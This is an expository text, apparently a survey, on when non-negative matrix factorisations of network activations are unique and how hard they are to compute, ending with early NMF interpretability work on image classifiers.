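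Preferring sparser components would not help either, because each factorisation has ten zeros. Swapping both channels 1 and 3 and crops 1 and 2 leaves A unchanged but turns one factorisation into the other, so any criterion that treats all channels and all crops alike must give them the same score.

A similarity score could also make the disagreement look small. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they share no channels. The best pairing of the components of factorisation 1 with those of factorisation 2 has similarities of 0.87, 0.87 and 0.5. Non-negative directions never have a negative cosine, so even different directions can easily have moderately high similarities.

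### Why unique answers need zeros

Non-negativity restricts small changes of Q only through entries of U and W that are already zero, because a sufficiently small change cannot make a positive entry negative. If U and W had no zeros, every small change of Q would give another valid factorisation. Krone and Kubjas explain that, in the cone picture, a zero in W means that a direction lies on the boundary of the orthant and cannot move outwards, while a zero in U means that a row of A lies on the boundary of the cone, so the cone cannot shrink there.

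The zeros also have to be in the right places. Suppose that the direction of component 1 includes every channel that the direction of component 2 includes. Then we can subtract a small multiple ε of direction 2 from direction 1 without creating a negative entry, and make up for it by adding ε times the usage of component 1 to the usage of component 2:

u₁(w₁ − εw₂)ᵀ + (u₂ + εu₁)w₂ᵀ = u₁w₁ᵀ + u₂w₂ᵀ.

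The product is the same, but direction 1 has changed. The same argument applies with U and W swapped, so a factorisation can be unique only if no component's set of channels contains another's and no component's set of image positions contains another's. Huang (2016), in *Constrained Matrix and Tensor Factorization*, points out that every column of U and W must then have at least one zero.

A component that is active everywhere violates this condition. Donoho and Stodden found an example in Swimmer, a set of 256 artificial images of a stick figure with a torso and four limbs. Each limb can take four positions, and every combination occurs once. When they ran Lee and Seung's algorithm on these images, it separated all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. Because every image contains the torso and exactly one position of each limb, a factorisation can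 attach the torso to all four positions of one limb, or divide it among the limbs in any proportions, without changing any image. Activity that is present at every position in a network layer could appear in other components in the same way.

Another test is to count zeros. Krone and Kubjas show that, apart from certain degenerate cases, a unique factorisation has at least r² − r + 1 zeros in U and W together, or 7 for three components and 21 for five. One degenerate case they construct is a unique factorisation with four components and 12 zeros, one fewer than the formula requires. The test is weak for activation tables, where U alone may have thousands of entries. The four-crop example has ten zeros, three more than the minimum, and also meets the condition on sets of channels and crops, but it still has two factorisations.

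The zeros do not have to be in A. Donoho and Stodden argued that a table whose entries are all strictly positive always has many factorisations, since one can narrow the orthant slightly and it will still contain the data. But the orthant has as many edges as there are channels, so this argument applies only when r equals the number of channels. With fewer components, a table without any zeros can have a unique factorisation. An example from Huang becomes, after rescaling, a six-row usage table with the rows

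(1, 4, 0), (4, 1, 0), (4, 0, 1), (1, 0, 4), (0, 1, 4), (0, 4, 1),

and a direction table W with the same entries. The product UWᵀ is a 6 by 6 table whose smallest entry is 1, and its factorisation with three components is unique.

Replacing every 1 in both tables with 3 leaves the zeros in place, but the factorisation is no longer unique. It stops being unique once the weaker component in each row is at least half as strong as the stronger one. Uniqueness therefore also depends on how close the rows come to containing a single component.

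### Conditions that guarantee uniqueness

Donoho and Stodden gave three conditions under which NMF should recover the true parts of a set of images. Each image must be a non-negative sum of parts, each appearing in one of several positions. Each part in each position must have a pixel that nothing else affects. The set must contain every combination of positions. The Swimmer dataset was built to satisfy all three conditions, apart from the torso.

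As stated, the conditions are slightly too weak to guarantee a unique factorisation. Take two parts with two positions each, and let a single pixel represent each part in each position. The four possible images are (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). With r = 4, one exact factorisation uses the four single pixels as its directions, and another uses the four whole images. Both are non-negative, so non-negativity does not determine whether the directions are parts or wholes. The proof assumes that the images lacking any given component span r − 1 dimensions, but here they span two instead of three. The Q argument does not apply either, because it requires r to equal the rank of the table, which is only 3.

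The second of their conditions is now known as separability. A usage table is separable if every component appears alone in at least one row, and a direction table is separable if every component has a channel that no other component uses. Gillis and Rajkó state that the factorisation is unique if both tables are separable. In a network, every concept would need at least one image position where it appears alone and a channel in the layer that no other concept uses. Gillis and Rajkó describe this double requirement as rather strong and say that most data sets do not meet it.

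Having only one separable table does not guarantee that the factorisation is unique. Any table A equals the identity matrix times A, and in this factorisation every component appears alone in one row of the identity matrix. For [[5, 4], [4, 5]], this factorisation is the s = 0.8 end of the range of answers.

The sufficiently scattered condition is a weaker requirement that still guarantees uniqueness. For three components, we can divide each row of U by its total and plot it in a triangle. A corner of the triangle represents a row with only one component, and the opposite side represents rows in which that component is absent. Separability requires a row at each corner. The sufficiently scattered condition requires the rows to be spread widely enough that the polygon around them contains the largest circle that fits in the triangle. For any r, the cone generated by the rows of U must contain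 all the points x that satisfy

x₁ + … + xᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) · ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Donoho and Stodden called this region the "ice-cream cone". A further requirement limits where the rows may only just reach its boundary.

Huang proves that the factorisation is unique if both U and W are sufficiently scattered. In coordinates where the r directions are the axes, an alternative factorisation corresponds to a cone with r edges that contains the rows of U and fits inside a region determined by W. If both tables are sufficiently scattered, this cone contains the ice-cream cone and lies inside a wider circular cone. The only cones with r edges that fit between the two are the orthant and rotated copies of it. The further requirement rules out the rotated copies, which leaves the original factorisation.

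A sufficiently scattered table has at least r − 1 zeros in every column. The four-crop example fails this test because component 3 has only one zero among its usages and only one in its direction.

Tests with random tables suggest that factors with enough zeros usually satisfy the condition. Huang multiplied random factors with 30 components, in which between 50% and 80% of the entries were non-zero, and NMF recovered the original factors almost perfectly in all 100 trials at each density. Fu and colleagues report that for random tables, having r − 1 zeros in each column is nearly always enough. But the zeros in these tests were scattered at random. In a trained network, two concepts may nearly always occur together, and some activity may be present everywhere, so we cannot assume that factors with as many zeros would satisfy the condition as often.

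One can check whether a particular factorisation meets the sufficiently scattered condition, although this is NP-hard in general. *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) formulates the check as an optimisation problem for the commercial solver Gurobi. On synthetic tables with up to ten components, the check took a few seconds on average. With 20 components, it often reached a five-minute limit without an answer.

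They also checked factorisations of five hyperspectral images, which record the light from each pixel at many wavelengths. The tables of how much of each material a pixel contains were sufficiently scattered in three cases (with four, six and seven components) but not in the other two (with three and four). In the three that passed, this guarantees uniqueness for minimum-volume NMF, a variant that favours directions enclosing a small volume. For ordinary NMF, the guarantee would also require the table of directions to be sufficiently scattered.

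A factorisation that fails the check may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives the first necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness in semi-NMF, where directions may have negative entries. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) extends the idea of scattering to tensors, which are tables with three or more indices.

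### When only some of the directions are fixed

Even when a factorisation is not unique, some of its directions may appear in every alternative. Gillis and Rajkó call this partial identifiability. Chemists had been interested in it for some time, because they may need to identify one substance in a mixture even if the others remain uncertain.

One of their examples, multiplied by ten, has three rows:

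(0, 10, 5, 5), (10, 0, 2, 8), (10, 0, 8, 2).

Every exact factorisation with three components includes the direction (0, 10, 5, 5). The second and third rows are zero in channel 2, so building them takes two directions that are also zero there. Both of these directions must include channel 1, because channels 1 and 2 together always equal channels 3 and 4 together in this table, so a direction with neither channel 1 nor channel 2 would be zero everywhere. The first row is zero in channel 1, so it cannot use either of them. The remaining direction must therefore build the first row by itself, so it is proportional to that row.

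The other two directions are not fixed. They could be (10, 0, 0, 10) and (10, 0, 10, 0), or the second and third rows, or many pairs in between. A researcher could reasonably treat the first component as a property of the data, but not the other two.

One of their theorems gives a test for a single direction in an exact factorisation with r equal to the rank. The direction of component k is the same in every alternative if two things hold:

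- Some row of A uses component k alone.
- On the channels where direction k is zero, the other r − 1 directions are linearly independent.

A computer can check both quickly. The test is sufficient but not necessary. It doesn't cover the example above, where direction 1 is zero in only one channel, so that example needs another of their theorems. Once the test has established one direction, it can sometimes establish others when applied to a smaller table containing only the rows that cannot contain the first.

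Gillis and Rajkó applied the test to a collection of 9,394 documents with a vocabulary of 19,528 words. They computed factorisations with every number of components from 1 to 100, using a method that takes its directions from the data. The test showed that each was unique as a factorisation of its approximation Â. The original table had rank at least 800, so it has no exact factorisation with 100 or fewer components. Another approximation of the same documents, with a similar error, could have different components and pass the same test.

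The same limit applies to network activations. One can calculate whether Â has other factorisations, but this does not show whether a different Â would have fitted the activations about as well.

### What averaging over positions does to the zeros

ReLU produces many exact zeros. *Compressing DMA Engine* (2017) reports that on average 62% of activations were zero in the image networks it examined, with a maximum of 93%. These zeros are partly a result of training. According to *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), about half of ReLU outputs are non-zero in a typical network with random weights, but only about 3% are in a trained T5, a language model. Trained convolutional networks are also sparse, though less so.

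These figures describe activations at individual positions, but some methods average the activations over positions before running NMF. In *CRAFT* (2022), each row of A represents a crop of an image. For convolutional networks, *CRAFT* averages the activations over all positions in the crop, which is called global average pooling. A channel's average is zero only if the channel is zero at every position.

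Averaging activations over positions can make a unique factorisation non-unique. Suppose each crop has nine positions and the layer has two channels, and every position activates one channel at strength 9 and leaves the other at zero. Before averaging, every row is (9, 0) or (0, 9), and the factorisation is unique. If one crop has five (9, 0) rows and four (0, 9) rows, and another has four and five, their averages are (5, 4) and (4, 5). These averages form the table that has a continuous range of factorisations.

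More generally, averaging never rules out an alternative factorisation, because the average of several rows lies inside any cone that contains those rows. A set of directions that fits the individual positions exactly therefore also fits the crops exactly. If the rank stays the same, the crops have at least as many exact factorisations as the positions.

But some useful zeros survive pooling. If the unpooled table is UWᵀ, averaging changes U but not W, so the zeros in the directions remain. A usage also stays at zero if the component is absent from the whole crop. Crops that contain little besides one concept therefore help keep the factorisation unique, unlike crops that nearly all contain the same mixture.

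The sparsity of individual positions is not enough to determine how many zeros remain in A after pooling. If a channel were zero at each position independently with probability 62%, the chance that it would be zero at all 49 positions of a 7 by 7 grid would be less than one in a billion. In practice the positions are not independent, because a channel in a deep layer may respond only to certain kinds of object and be zero throughout a crop that contains none of them. A researcher would have to count the zeros in the pooled table and then check U and W, because even a table without zeros can have a unique factorisation.

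### Exact ties, near ties and poor stationary points

Two runs may produce different components because their factorisations fit the activations equally well, because they fit almost equally well, or because at least one run stopped at a poor stationary point. Each cause calls for a different response.

The two factorisations of the four-crop table are an exact tie, because their errors are equal. Multiplying out UWᵀ for each run shows whether the ambiguity comes from a matrix Q. If the products agree but the directions differ, both runs found the same approximation and divided it up differently. Using a better algorithm or a longer run would not settle the choice between them, which requires extra assumptions or evidence from outside the table.

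Two factorisations nearly tie when one fits only slightly better than the other. If we change crop 1 in the four-crop example from (0, 2, 4, 2) to (0, 1.8, 4, 2.2), factorisation 1 still fits exactly, with usages of 1.1, 0.9 and 0 for this crop, and it is now the only exact answer. But the directions of factorisation 2 can reproduce the table with a squared error of about 0.058, or 0.07% of the sum of the squared activations. In a real layer, where even the best approximation may leave a much larger error, such a small difference would be poor evidence for one set of concepts over another. A slightly different selection of images could make the other factorisation fit better.

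Theorems about exact factorisations do not show how much noise a unique factorisation can tolerate. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) studies this for the minimum-volume variant, under a stricter form of the scattering condition.

A poor stationary point, such as the saddle where ANLS stopped in the earlier example, has a clearly higher error than the best known factorisation, so a researcher can discard it. If its components differ from those of a better run, that is not evidence that two different factorisations fit the data equally well.

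Repeated runs can reveal that several factorisations fit equally well, but cannot prove that only one does. Gillis and Rajkó note that different starting points may expose non-uniqueness but do not in general produce every solution. Krone and Kubjas treat repeated agreement as evidence of uniqueness, which is reasonable if the starts are varied. On the four-crop table, random starts that favour no channel or crop are equally likely to lead to either answer, so ten runs that all reached an exact fit would all give the same answer only about once in 500 times. Without this symmetry, nearly all the starts might lead to one answer, and hundreds of runs could miss an equally good alternative.

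## Why the best factorisation is hard to compute

Finding the best NMF of a table is NP-hard in general, but some versions of the problem are much easier than others. The difficulty depends on whether we want an exact factorisation or the best approximation, and on whether r is fixed, say at 2, or may grow with the table. For a fixed r, a method counts as polynomial-time if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the table, even if it grows very quickly with r.

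| | Deciding whether an exact factorisation exists | Finding the best approximation |
|---|---|---|
| r fixed | Polynomial time for every r | Polynomial time for r = 1, NP-hard for r = 2 |
| r part of the input | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When r is part of the input, finding the best approximation is hard because exact factorisation is hard. The best approximation has zero error exactly when an exact factorisation exists, so a program that always found the best approximation could also determine whether an exact one exists. For a fixed r, this argument doesn't show that approximation is hard, because the exact problem is easy. Until the autumn of 2026, no one knew whether the best approximation with two components was also easy to find.

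### One or two components

With one component, the SVD gives the best factorisation, because its first pair of singular vectors can be non-negative. This depends on using the squared error. *On the Complexity of Low-Rank Matrix Signing and Entrywise Power Matrix Factorization* (2026) lists changes that make the best rank-one approximation NP-hard to find even without a sign constraint, such as minimising the sum of absolute errors, weighting entries differently, or leaving some entries out.

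Exact factorisation with two components is also easy, for a geometric reason given by Gillis and Glineur (2008) in *Nonnegative Factorization and The Maximum Edge Biclique Problem*. If A has rank 2, its rows lie in a plane, and because they have no negative entries, they lie within a wedge of that plane. The two rows at the edges of the wedge, which are the pair with the largest angle between them, can serve as the directions. Every other row is a non-negative combination of these two. This method doesn't work for three components, because a cone in three dimensions can have any number of edges.

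The same trick sometimes gives the best approximation with two components. If the SVD's rank-2 approximation has no negative entries, we can factorise it exactly into two non-negative components, and no NMF with two components can have a lower error. The problem is difficult when the SVD's approximation has a negative entry. This seems likely for activation tables, because they contain many exact zeros and an unconstrained approximation of a zero can easily come out slightly negative.

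### Fitting a simplex between points and walls

In the four-crop example, a triangle had to fit inside a square and contain four points. Vavasis shows that every exact NMF in which r equals the rank of A is a problem of this kind in r − 1 dimensions. The triangle becomes a simplex, its generalisation with r corners (a tetrahedron in three dimensions), and the square becomes a polyhedron, a region bounded by flat walls.

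Each row of A becomes a point and each channel becomes a wall. Up to scaling, a channel's activation in a row is the distance from that row's point to that channel's wall. As before, the corners of the simplex are the directions, and the simplex must contain all the points and stay inside the walls. A program can convert either problem into the other in polynomial time, so if fitting the simplex is NP-hard, exact NMF is too.

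Vavasis proves that finding the best factorisation is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem has a number of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each made of three literals, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The question is whether some choice of values makes at least one literal true in every clause. With m variables there are 2ᵐ choices, and every known method takes exponential time on some problems.

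The translation represents each variable by its own copy of the four-crop arrangement. Only two triangles fit in each copy, so one can stand for "true" and the other for "false". Vavasis arranges the points so that exactly three of the simplex's corners must belong to each copy, and these corners must form one of the two triangles. Any simplex that fits therefore gives every variable a value.

The clauses link the copies together. Each clause has an extra coordinate, and the simplex must also contain one additional point, which is a mixture of corners from all the copies. Each false literal in a clause adds at least 1/(8m) to the mixture's coordinate for that clause. That coordinate must equal 2.5/(8m), so a clause can have at most two false literals. A simplex can therefore fit only if every clause has at least one true literal. Conversely, Vavasis shows how to build a simplex from any choice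 of values that satisfies the formula.

For example, the single clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" becomes a table with 15 rows and 22 channels, to be factorised with 11 components. The allowance for the clause is 2.5/24, or about 0.104, and each false literal uses about 0.042 of it. Setting all three variables to false would use 0.125, which exceeds the allowance, but the other seven assignments each lead to an exact factorisation.

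This small table is easy to factorise. The difficulty comes from formulas with many variables and clauses, where a triangle that suits one clause may be wrong for another. The translation uses only whole numbers whose values grow polynomially with the size of the formula, so the problem is "strongly" NP-hard, meaning that it is hard even without long numbers.

The difficulty lies in choosing the corners jointly. Vavasis shows that if a researcher already knew all but one of the directions of an exact factorisation, linear programming, an efficient method for problems with linear constraints, could find the last.

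Vavasis's proof is the standard reference, but it wasn't the first. Shitov's *A Universality Theorem for Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) traces the hardness of exact NMF to a lemma in a 1993 paper by Jiang and Ravikumar about finite automata. Few people used NMF at the time, and many who later worked on it seem to have missed the lemma. Shitov's *The nonnegative rank of a matrix* (2016) gives a much shorter proof. Vavasis's result is still stronger, because it shows that exact NMF is hard even when r equals the ordinary rank of the table.

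### Why "NP-complete" is the wrong word

Some well-known papers cite Vavasis for a proof that NMF is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. Vavasis proved only that NMF is NP-hard and, as Shitov notes, left open whether it belongs to NP.

The obvious evidence for a "yes" answer would be the factorisation itself, but there may be no way to write it down. One of Shitov's examples starts with a table that has some unknown entries, with the rows

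(1, 1, a), (b, c, 1), (d, 2, c).

To fill in the table so that one component is enough, we must make all the rows proportional. From the second column, row 3 must be twice row 1, so c = 2a, and row 2 must be c times row 1, so ca = 1. Then c² = 2, so c is the square root of 2, which is irrational. Shitov then replaces the unknown entries with extra rows, columns and components. The result is an ordinary table of rational numbers whose smallest exact factorisation requires irrational numbers.

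The universality theorem applies to any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. From the equation, Shitov constructs a table and a number r. The table's exact factorisations into r components correspond one to one, apart from order and scale, to the equation's solutions with all variables between 0 and 1. For example, x² + y² = 1 would give a table whose exact factorisations form a quarter of a circle. The set of equally good answers can therefore have almost any shape, not only the intervals and pairs of the earlier examples.

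Exact NMF is therefore as hard as the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Problems of this difficulty are called ∃R-complete. They are at least as hard as every problem in NP, but nobody knows whether they belong to NP, so exact NMF is not known to be NP-complete. Shitov's theorem does not cover Vavasis's case, in which r equals the rank, and Shitov describes the corresponding result for that case as yet to be discovered.

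Extra conditions can make the problem this hard even with two components. Majumdar (2026), in *Constrained Nonnegative Gram Feasibility is ∃R-Complete*, studies symmetric tables in which only some entries are known and others must satisfy linear relations. Deciding whether such a table can equal HHᵀ, where H is non-negative and has two columns, is ∃R-complete. The wedge argument does not apply here because it requires a complete table.

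### Exact factorisation when r is fixed

We can write exact NMF as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities by treating every entry of U and W as an unknown. General methods for solving such systems always finish, but their running time is exponential in the number of unknowns. Exact NMF has (n + p)r unknowns, so the running time is exponential in the size of the table even when r is 3.

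*Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gives a method in which the number of unknowns depends only on r. The idea is simplest when r equals the rank of A. All the possible direction tables then span the same space, so once we have a basis for that space, r² numbers determine W. Another r² determine U. The system still has an equation or inequality for each entry, but only 2r² unknowns.

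If r is larger than the rank, different rows may need different transformations, and Arora and colleagues used up to 2ʳ for each table. Their running time was about (np)^(r²2ʳ). Moitra (2012), in *A Singly-Exponential Time Algorithm for Computing Nonnegative Rank*, showed that all these transformations depend on a small set of shared numbers. This brought the number of unknowns back to 2r² and the running time to (np)^O(r²), where O(r²) means at most a constant times r².

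A modest number of concepts for a network layer is r = 25, and the earlier table from ten images has about a million entries. Moitra's method reduces the number of unknowns from 61,800 to 1,250, but if we take the constant in the exponent to be 1, it still needs about a million to the power r² = 625, or 10³⁷⁵⁰ steps. Doubling the number of images would multiply this by about 10¹⁸⁸. Even with five components, the method would need about 10¹⁵⁰ steps. The result is important for the theory, but the algorithm is far too slow to run on a layer.

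If the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture, is true, the exponent cannot grow more slowly than r. Arora and colleagues show this by starting from d-SUM, which asks whether some d numbers from a list, possibly with repeats, add up to exactly d/2. They replace Vavasis's square with a hexagon into which exactly N triangles fit, one for each of the N numbers in the list. Each hexagon stores one of the d choices, so the whole construction needs only 3d + 2 components. An algorithm for exact NMF whose exponent grew more slowly than r could be used to solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, which the hypothesis rules out. Even an exponent of r would mean about 10¹⁵⁰ steps for our table with 25 components.

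Working on a small part of the table doesn't avoid the problem, because the part may need fewer components than the whole. For every m, Moitra constructs a 3m by 3m table that needs at least four components for an exact factorisation, even though any selection of fewer than m rows needs at most three. By contrast, a table of ordinary rank 4 always contains four rows that have rank 4 on their own.

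A table of real activations rarely has an exact factorisation with a small r, so these algorithms would usually just show that none exists. For approximate factorisation, Arora and colleagues give an algorithm with a weaker guarantee, which runs in polynomial time for fixed r and ε. If some NMF has an error of ε times the size of A, both measured in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the algorithm finds one with a relative error of at most a constant times r^¼·√ε. With r = 25 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.71 times the constant. A factorisation of all zeros has a relative error of 1, so the guarantee is close to useless at this noise level.

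### When every component appears alone somewhere

Separable tables, in which every component appears alone in some row, are the main exception. Every direction is then already a row of A, up to scale, and the only task is to work out which rows they are. Trying every set of r rows would take too long, but Arora and colleagues give a method that is polynomial in n, p and r together:

1. Remove any rows of zeros and divide every other row by its total.
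2. For each row, use linear programming to check whether it is a weighted average of the other rows, ignoring exact copies of itself.
3. Keep the rows that are not. Arora and colleagues call them "loners", and they are the directions.
4. Find the usages by non-negative least squares.

In the toy table at the start, the rows (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 6) become (0.67, 0.33, 0), (0, 0.25, 0.75) and (0.18, 0.27, 0.55). The first two are loners, and they give the directions we started with. The third is not, because it is 3/11 of the first plus 8/11 of the second. In the four-crop table, all four rows are loners, so the table has no separable factorisation with three components.

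The method also tolerates some noise, provided the directions are different enough from one another. Let α be the smallest distance from any direction to the weighted averages of the others, measured as the sum of absolute differences across channels. Let ε be the most that noise can move any row, measured in the same way. The guarantee holds if 20ε/α + 13ε is less than α, and the error in each row is then at most 10ε/α + 7ε. For α = 0.5, ε can be almost 0.01, which is 1% of a row's total. This is a worst-case bound, so the method may do better on a given table.

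Arora and colleagues consider approximate separability a mild assumption in many applications. For text, they point out that a topic often has a word that hardly ever occurs in other topics. For activations, the equivalent is an image position or crop where only one component is active. Such a position plausibly exists for a component that responds to clear sky, but is less likely for one that always occurs with others, such as a texture found only on one kind of object. A researcher would have to check whether the assumption holds for each layer and set of images.

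### Why one component is already hard with negative entries

Before anyone settled how hard it is to find the best approximation with two components, Gillis and Glineur proved that a related problem is NP-hard even for r = 1. In that problem, the table may contain negative numbers, but U and W may not.

The proof starts with the problem of finding the largest block of ones in a table of zeros and ones, where a block consists of the cells in which some chosen rows cross some chosen columns. The rows and columns need not be adjacent. This problem, known as maximum edge biclique, is NP-hard. The proof then replaces every 0 with a large negative number. A single non-negative component reduces the error where it covers ones but increases it sharply where it covers negative entries, so the best component picks out a largest block of ones.

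This also explains why HALS, the coordinate method described earlier, updates a component's usages and direction separately, which is easy. The ideal update would subtract all the other components from A and fit the usages and direction together to what remains, but the remaining table may have negative entries, and fitting a component to such a table is NP-hard in general.

### Why two components are hard without them

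The first proof that finding the best two-component approximation of a non-negative table is NP-hard was AI-generated. Vandaele recounts that Colbrook posted it on 11 September 2026 in OpenProblemsInNLA, an online repository of open problems. Vandaele had already begun work on a different construction, published in October, which shows that the problem is strongly NP-hard.

Vandaele's proof translates the CLIQUE problem into NMF. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A clique is a group of vertices in which every pair is joined. CLIQUE is the problem of deciding whether a graph contains a clique with at least J vertices, and it is NP-complete.

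Vandaele gets the effect of negative entries from a non-negative table by making one component overshoot the table's 0s. For a graph with N vertices, the table has N + 1 rows and columns. The upper-left N by N block has d = 20N³ along the diagonal, and elsewhere a 1 for every joined pair of vertices and a 0 for every other pair. The last row and column also contain d, except in the corner, which is (1 + 1/N)d². The entries in this row and column are so large that any good approximation must match them closely, and this nearly determines one of the two components. That component also puts N/(N + 1), slightly below 1, in every cell of the upper-left block.

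The approximation is now slightly too low for joined pairs, by 1/(N + 1), and much too high for the others, by N/(N + 1). It is far too low on the diagonal. The second component can only add to it. Spreading this component over a group of vertices reduces the error on the diagonal and at the joined pairs, but increases it wherever two vertices in the group are not joined. The best choice is to spread it evenly over a largest clique. With a clique of j vertices, the squared error is

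Tⱼ = ‖C‖²_F − (d − 1 + j/(N + 1))²,

where C is the table of errors that the first component leaves in the block. A larger clique gives a smaller error. Because of the square, a large d also magnifies the effect of each additional vertex.

The argument so far holds the first component fixed, but NMF can adjust both components. Most of Vandaele's proof shows that adjusting the first as well cannot lower the error by more than 20N², whatever the value of d. Setting d = 20N³ puts the error levels for successive clique sizes more than 20N² apart, so the lowest error determines the size of the largest clique.

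Vandaele illustrates this with a graph that has six vertices and ten edges: 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 1–6, 2–3, 2–5, 3–4, 3–6, 4–6 and 5–6. Its largest clique is {1, 3, 4, 6}. For this graph, d is 4,320 and the corner entry is 21,772,800.

| Vertices in the clique | Squared error with the first component fixed | Drop from the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93,274,982.9 | |
| 2 | 93,273,748.8 | 1,234.1 |
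| 3 | 93,272,514.7 | 1,234.1 |
| 4 | 93,271,280.6 | 1,234.1 |

Adjusting both components can lower the error by at most 20 × 6² = 720, which is less than the 1,234 between levels. The level for five vertices would be about 93,270,046, but no two-component NMF of this table can have an error below 93,270,560. Anyone who knew the lowest error could therefore conclude that the graph has no clique of five. Vandaele's best factorisation has an error of 93,271,277.6, so the adjustment lowered the error by only about 3 of the possible 720. After subtracting the part of the block determined by the last row and column, Vandaele found values of about 1,080 in the cells for vertices 1, 3, 4 and 6, and almost exactly zero in those for vertices 2 and 5.

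The example also shows how a method that improves the factorisation step by step can stop before reaching the best one. Vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a clique that no other vertex can join. If the second component is spread over these three and the first stays fixed, no small change to the second reduces the error. Yet the best factorisation uses a different group, which includes only two of the three vertices. Its error is lower by about 1,234 out of 93 million, or 0.0013%.

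Vandaele's theorem covers only r = 2, though it would be surprising if a larger fixed r made the problem easier. Vandaele also leaves open whether the problem remains hard when the entries are bounded by a constant (for instance, when they are all 0 or 1) or when the SVD's approximation has only one negative entry.

### What this means for a table of activations

Unless P equals NP, these results rule out any polynomial-time method that always finds the best factorisation. They concern worst cases, and the proofs use artificial tables. In Vandaele's example, the corner entry is about five thousand times larger than the diagonal entries, which are thousands of times larger than the zeros and ones that describe the graph. The proofs don't show that tables from trained networks are hard to factorise, and some of those tables may well be easy.

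A researcher can often judge how good a factorisation of a particular table is by comparing its error with that of the SVD, since no NMF with the same r can have a lower error. If the SVD leaves 10% of the sum of squared activations unexplained and an NMF leaves 10.4%, better optimisation could reduce the NMF's error by at most 0.4 percentage points. If the NMF leaves 20%, the comparison is less helpful, because the algorithm may have stopped at a poor stationary point or non-negativity may make an error that large unavoidable. More runs can show that the stationary point was poor by finding a lower error, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the error is unavoidable.

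Vandaele's theorem also does not rule out fast methods that are guaranteed to come close to the lowest error. In the six-vertex example, an error within 1% of the lowest could still be more than 900,000 above it, while the errors for cliques of three and four vertices differ by only 1,234. A 1% margin would usually be good enough for compressing a table, but it may not be for interpreting one, since factorisations with almost the same error can group the channels differently.

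Difficulty and non-uniqueness are separate problems. The table [[5, 4], [4, 5]] has a continuous range of exact factorisations, but finding one is trivial because the table's own rows can serve as the directions. Every rank-2 table without zeros is also easy to factorise, and its factorisation is not unique because the wedge around its rows can be widened while keeping the directions non-negative. A researcher can find a best factorisation of such a table immediately and still not know which directions to interpret.

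A factorisation can be unique and still hard to compute. If a polynomial equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1, Shitov's construction turns it into a table with exactly one factorisation of the chosen size, and finding that factorisation means solving the equation.

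## The first factorisations of image networks, 2018 to 2021

The first researchers to apply NMF to trained networks mainly wanted to know whether people could recognise the components, and mentioned uniqueness only briefly.

### Groups for a single photograph

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published in March 2018, used NMF to make a layer small enough to display. Its example was GoogLeNet, an image classifier whose neurons seemed unusually meaningful. A layer can have tens of thousands of neurons if we count every channel at every position. NMF reduced these to a handful of "neuron groups", each one a component.

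The article estimated the effect of a group on a class score s by a linear approximation. For component k this is

Σᵢⱼ Uᵢₖ Wⱼₖ · ∂s/∂Aᵢⱼ,

which multiplies the group's share of each activation by the rate at which the score responds to that activation. In one demonstration, NMF split a photograph of a dog and a cat into six groups. Two of them added about 3.75 each to the score for "Labrador retriever", and another subtracted 2.1. For "tiger cat" the largest positive effect was 1.2. These figures assume that the slopes would stay the same if the group disappeared, which is doubtful when several non-linear layers follow.

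The groups described only one image, and the article warned that they would not work well on another, so each new image needed its own factorisation. A "floppy ear" group in one image might have no counterpart in the next. The article also noted that any grouping loses information, and called its interfaces speculative. One was designed to make the groups in successive layers fit together by splitting each activation according to its effect on the later groups, but the authors were not confident that this was the best way.

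### Parts shared across a set of images

Three months later, Collins and colleagues introduced Deep Feature Factorization (DFF), which factorises the activations of many images together. They believed nobody had applied NMF to a trained network's activations before. They did not cite the March article, so they had probably not seen it.

DFF starts with a set of images that have something in common. It runs NMF on their activations with multiplicative updates, turns the columns of U into heat maps, and enlarges the maps to the size of the images. With five components, a single graphics card could process over 6,000 images at once, at less than a millisecond each. All the images share the same W, so component 2 has the same direction in every image, and its heat maps can be compared to find matching regions.

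Collins and colleagues argued in a conference poster that the zeros from ReLU make the factorisation less ill-posed. These zeros can rule out some alternative factorisations, but the four-crop table also has zeros and still has two exact factorisations.

The most detailed test used iCoseg, a benchmark of 38 sets of photographs, each set showing the same objects on a single occasion. Collins and colleagues chose five sets, with between 5 and 41 images each, and outlined the objects' parts by hand. They took activations from the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, a network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and ran NMF with r from 1 to 4.

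To score a component, they made a mask of the pixels whose heat-map values were in the top quarter for the whole set. They named the component after every part that the mask covered more than half of. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the mask and the named parts divided by the total area they cover together. The IoU results for two of the sets, in per cent, were as follows.

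| r | Gymnast | Elephants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole body 43 | whole body 65 |
| 2 | torso and waist 35; arms, legs and head 20 | torso, back and head 59; torso and legs 35 |
| 3 | torso and waist 38; arms and head 22; legs 33 | back and head 46; torso 25; legs 21 |
| 4 | torso and waist 40; torso, arms and head 33; legs 37; background 14 | torso, back and head 58; head 36; torso 20; legs 16 |

For the gymnast, one component covers most of the body. A second separates the limbs from the midsection, a third separates the arms from the legs, and a fourth picks out the beam. Collins and colleagues concluded that the network's activations form a hierarchy of concepts. The components for the elephants fit this description less well. At r = 4, one component covers the torso, back and head, much as one did at r = 2, and other components also cover the head and the torso.

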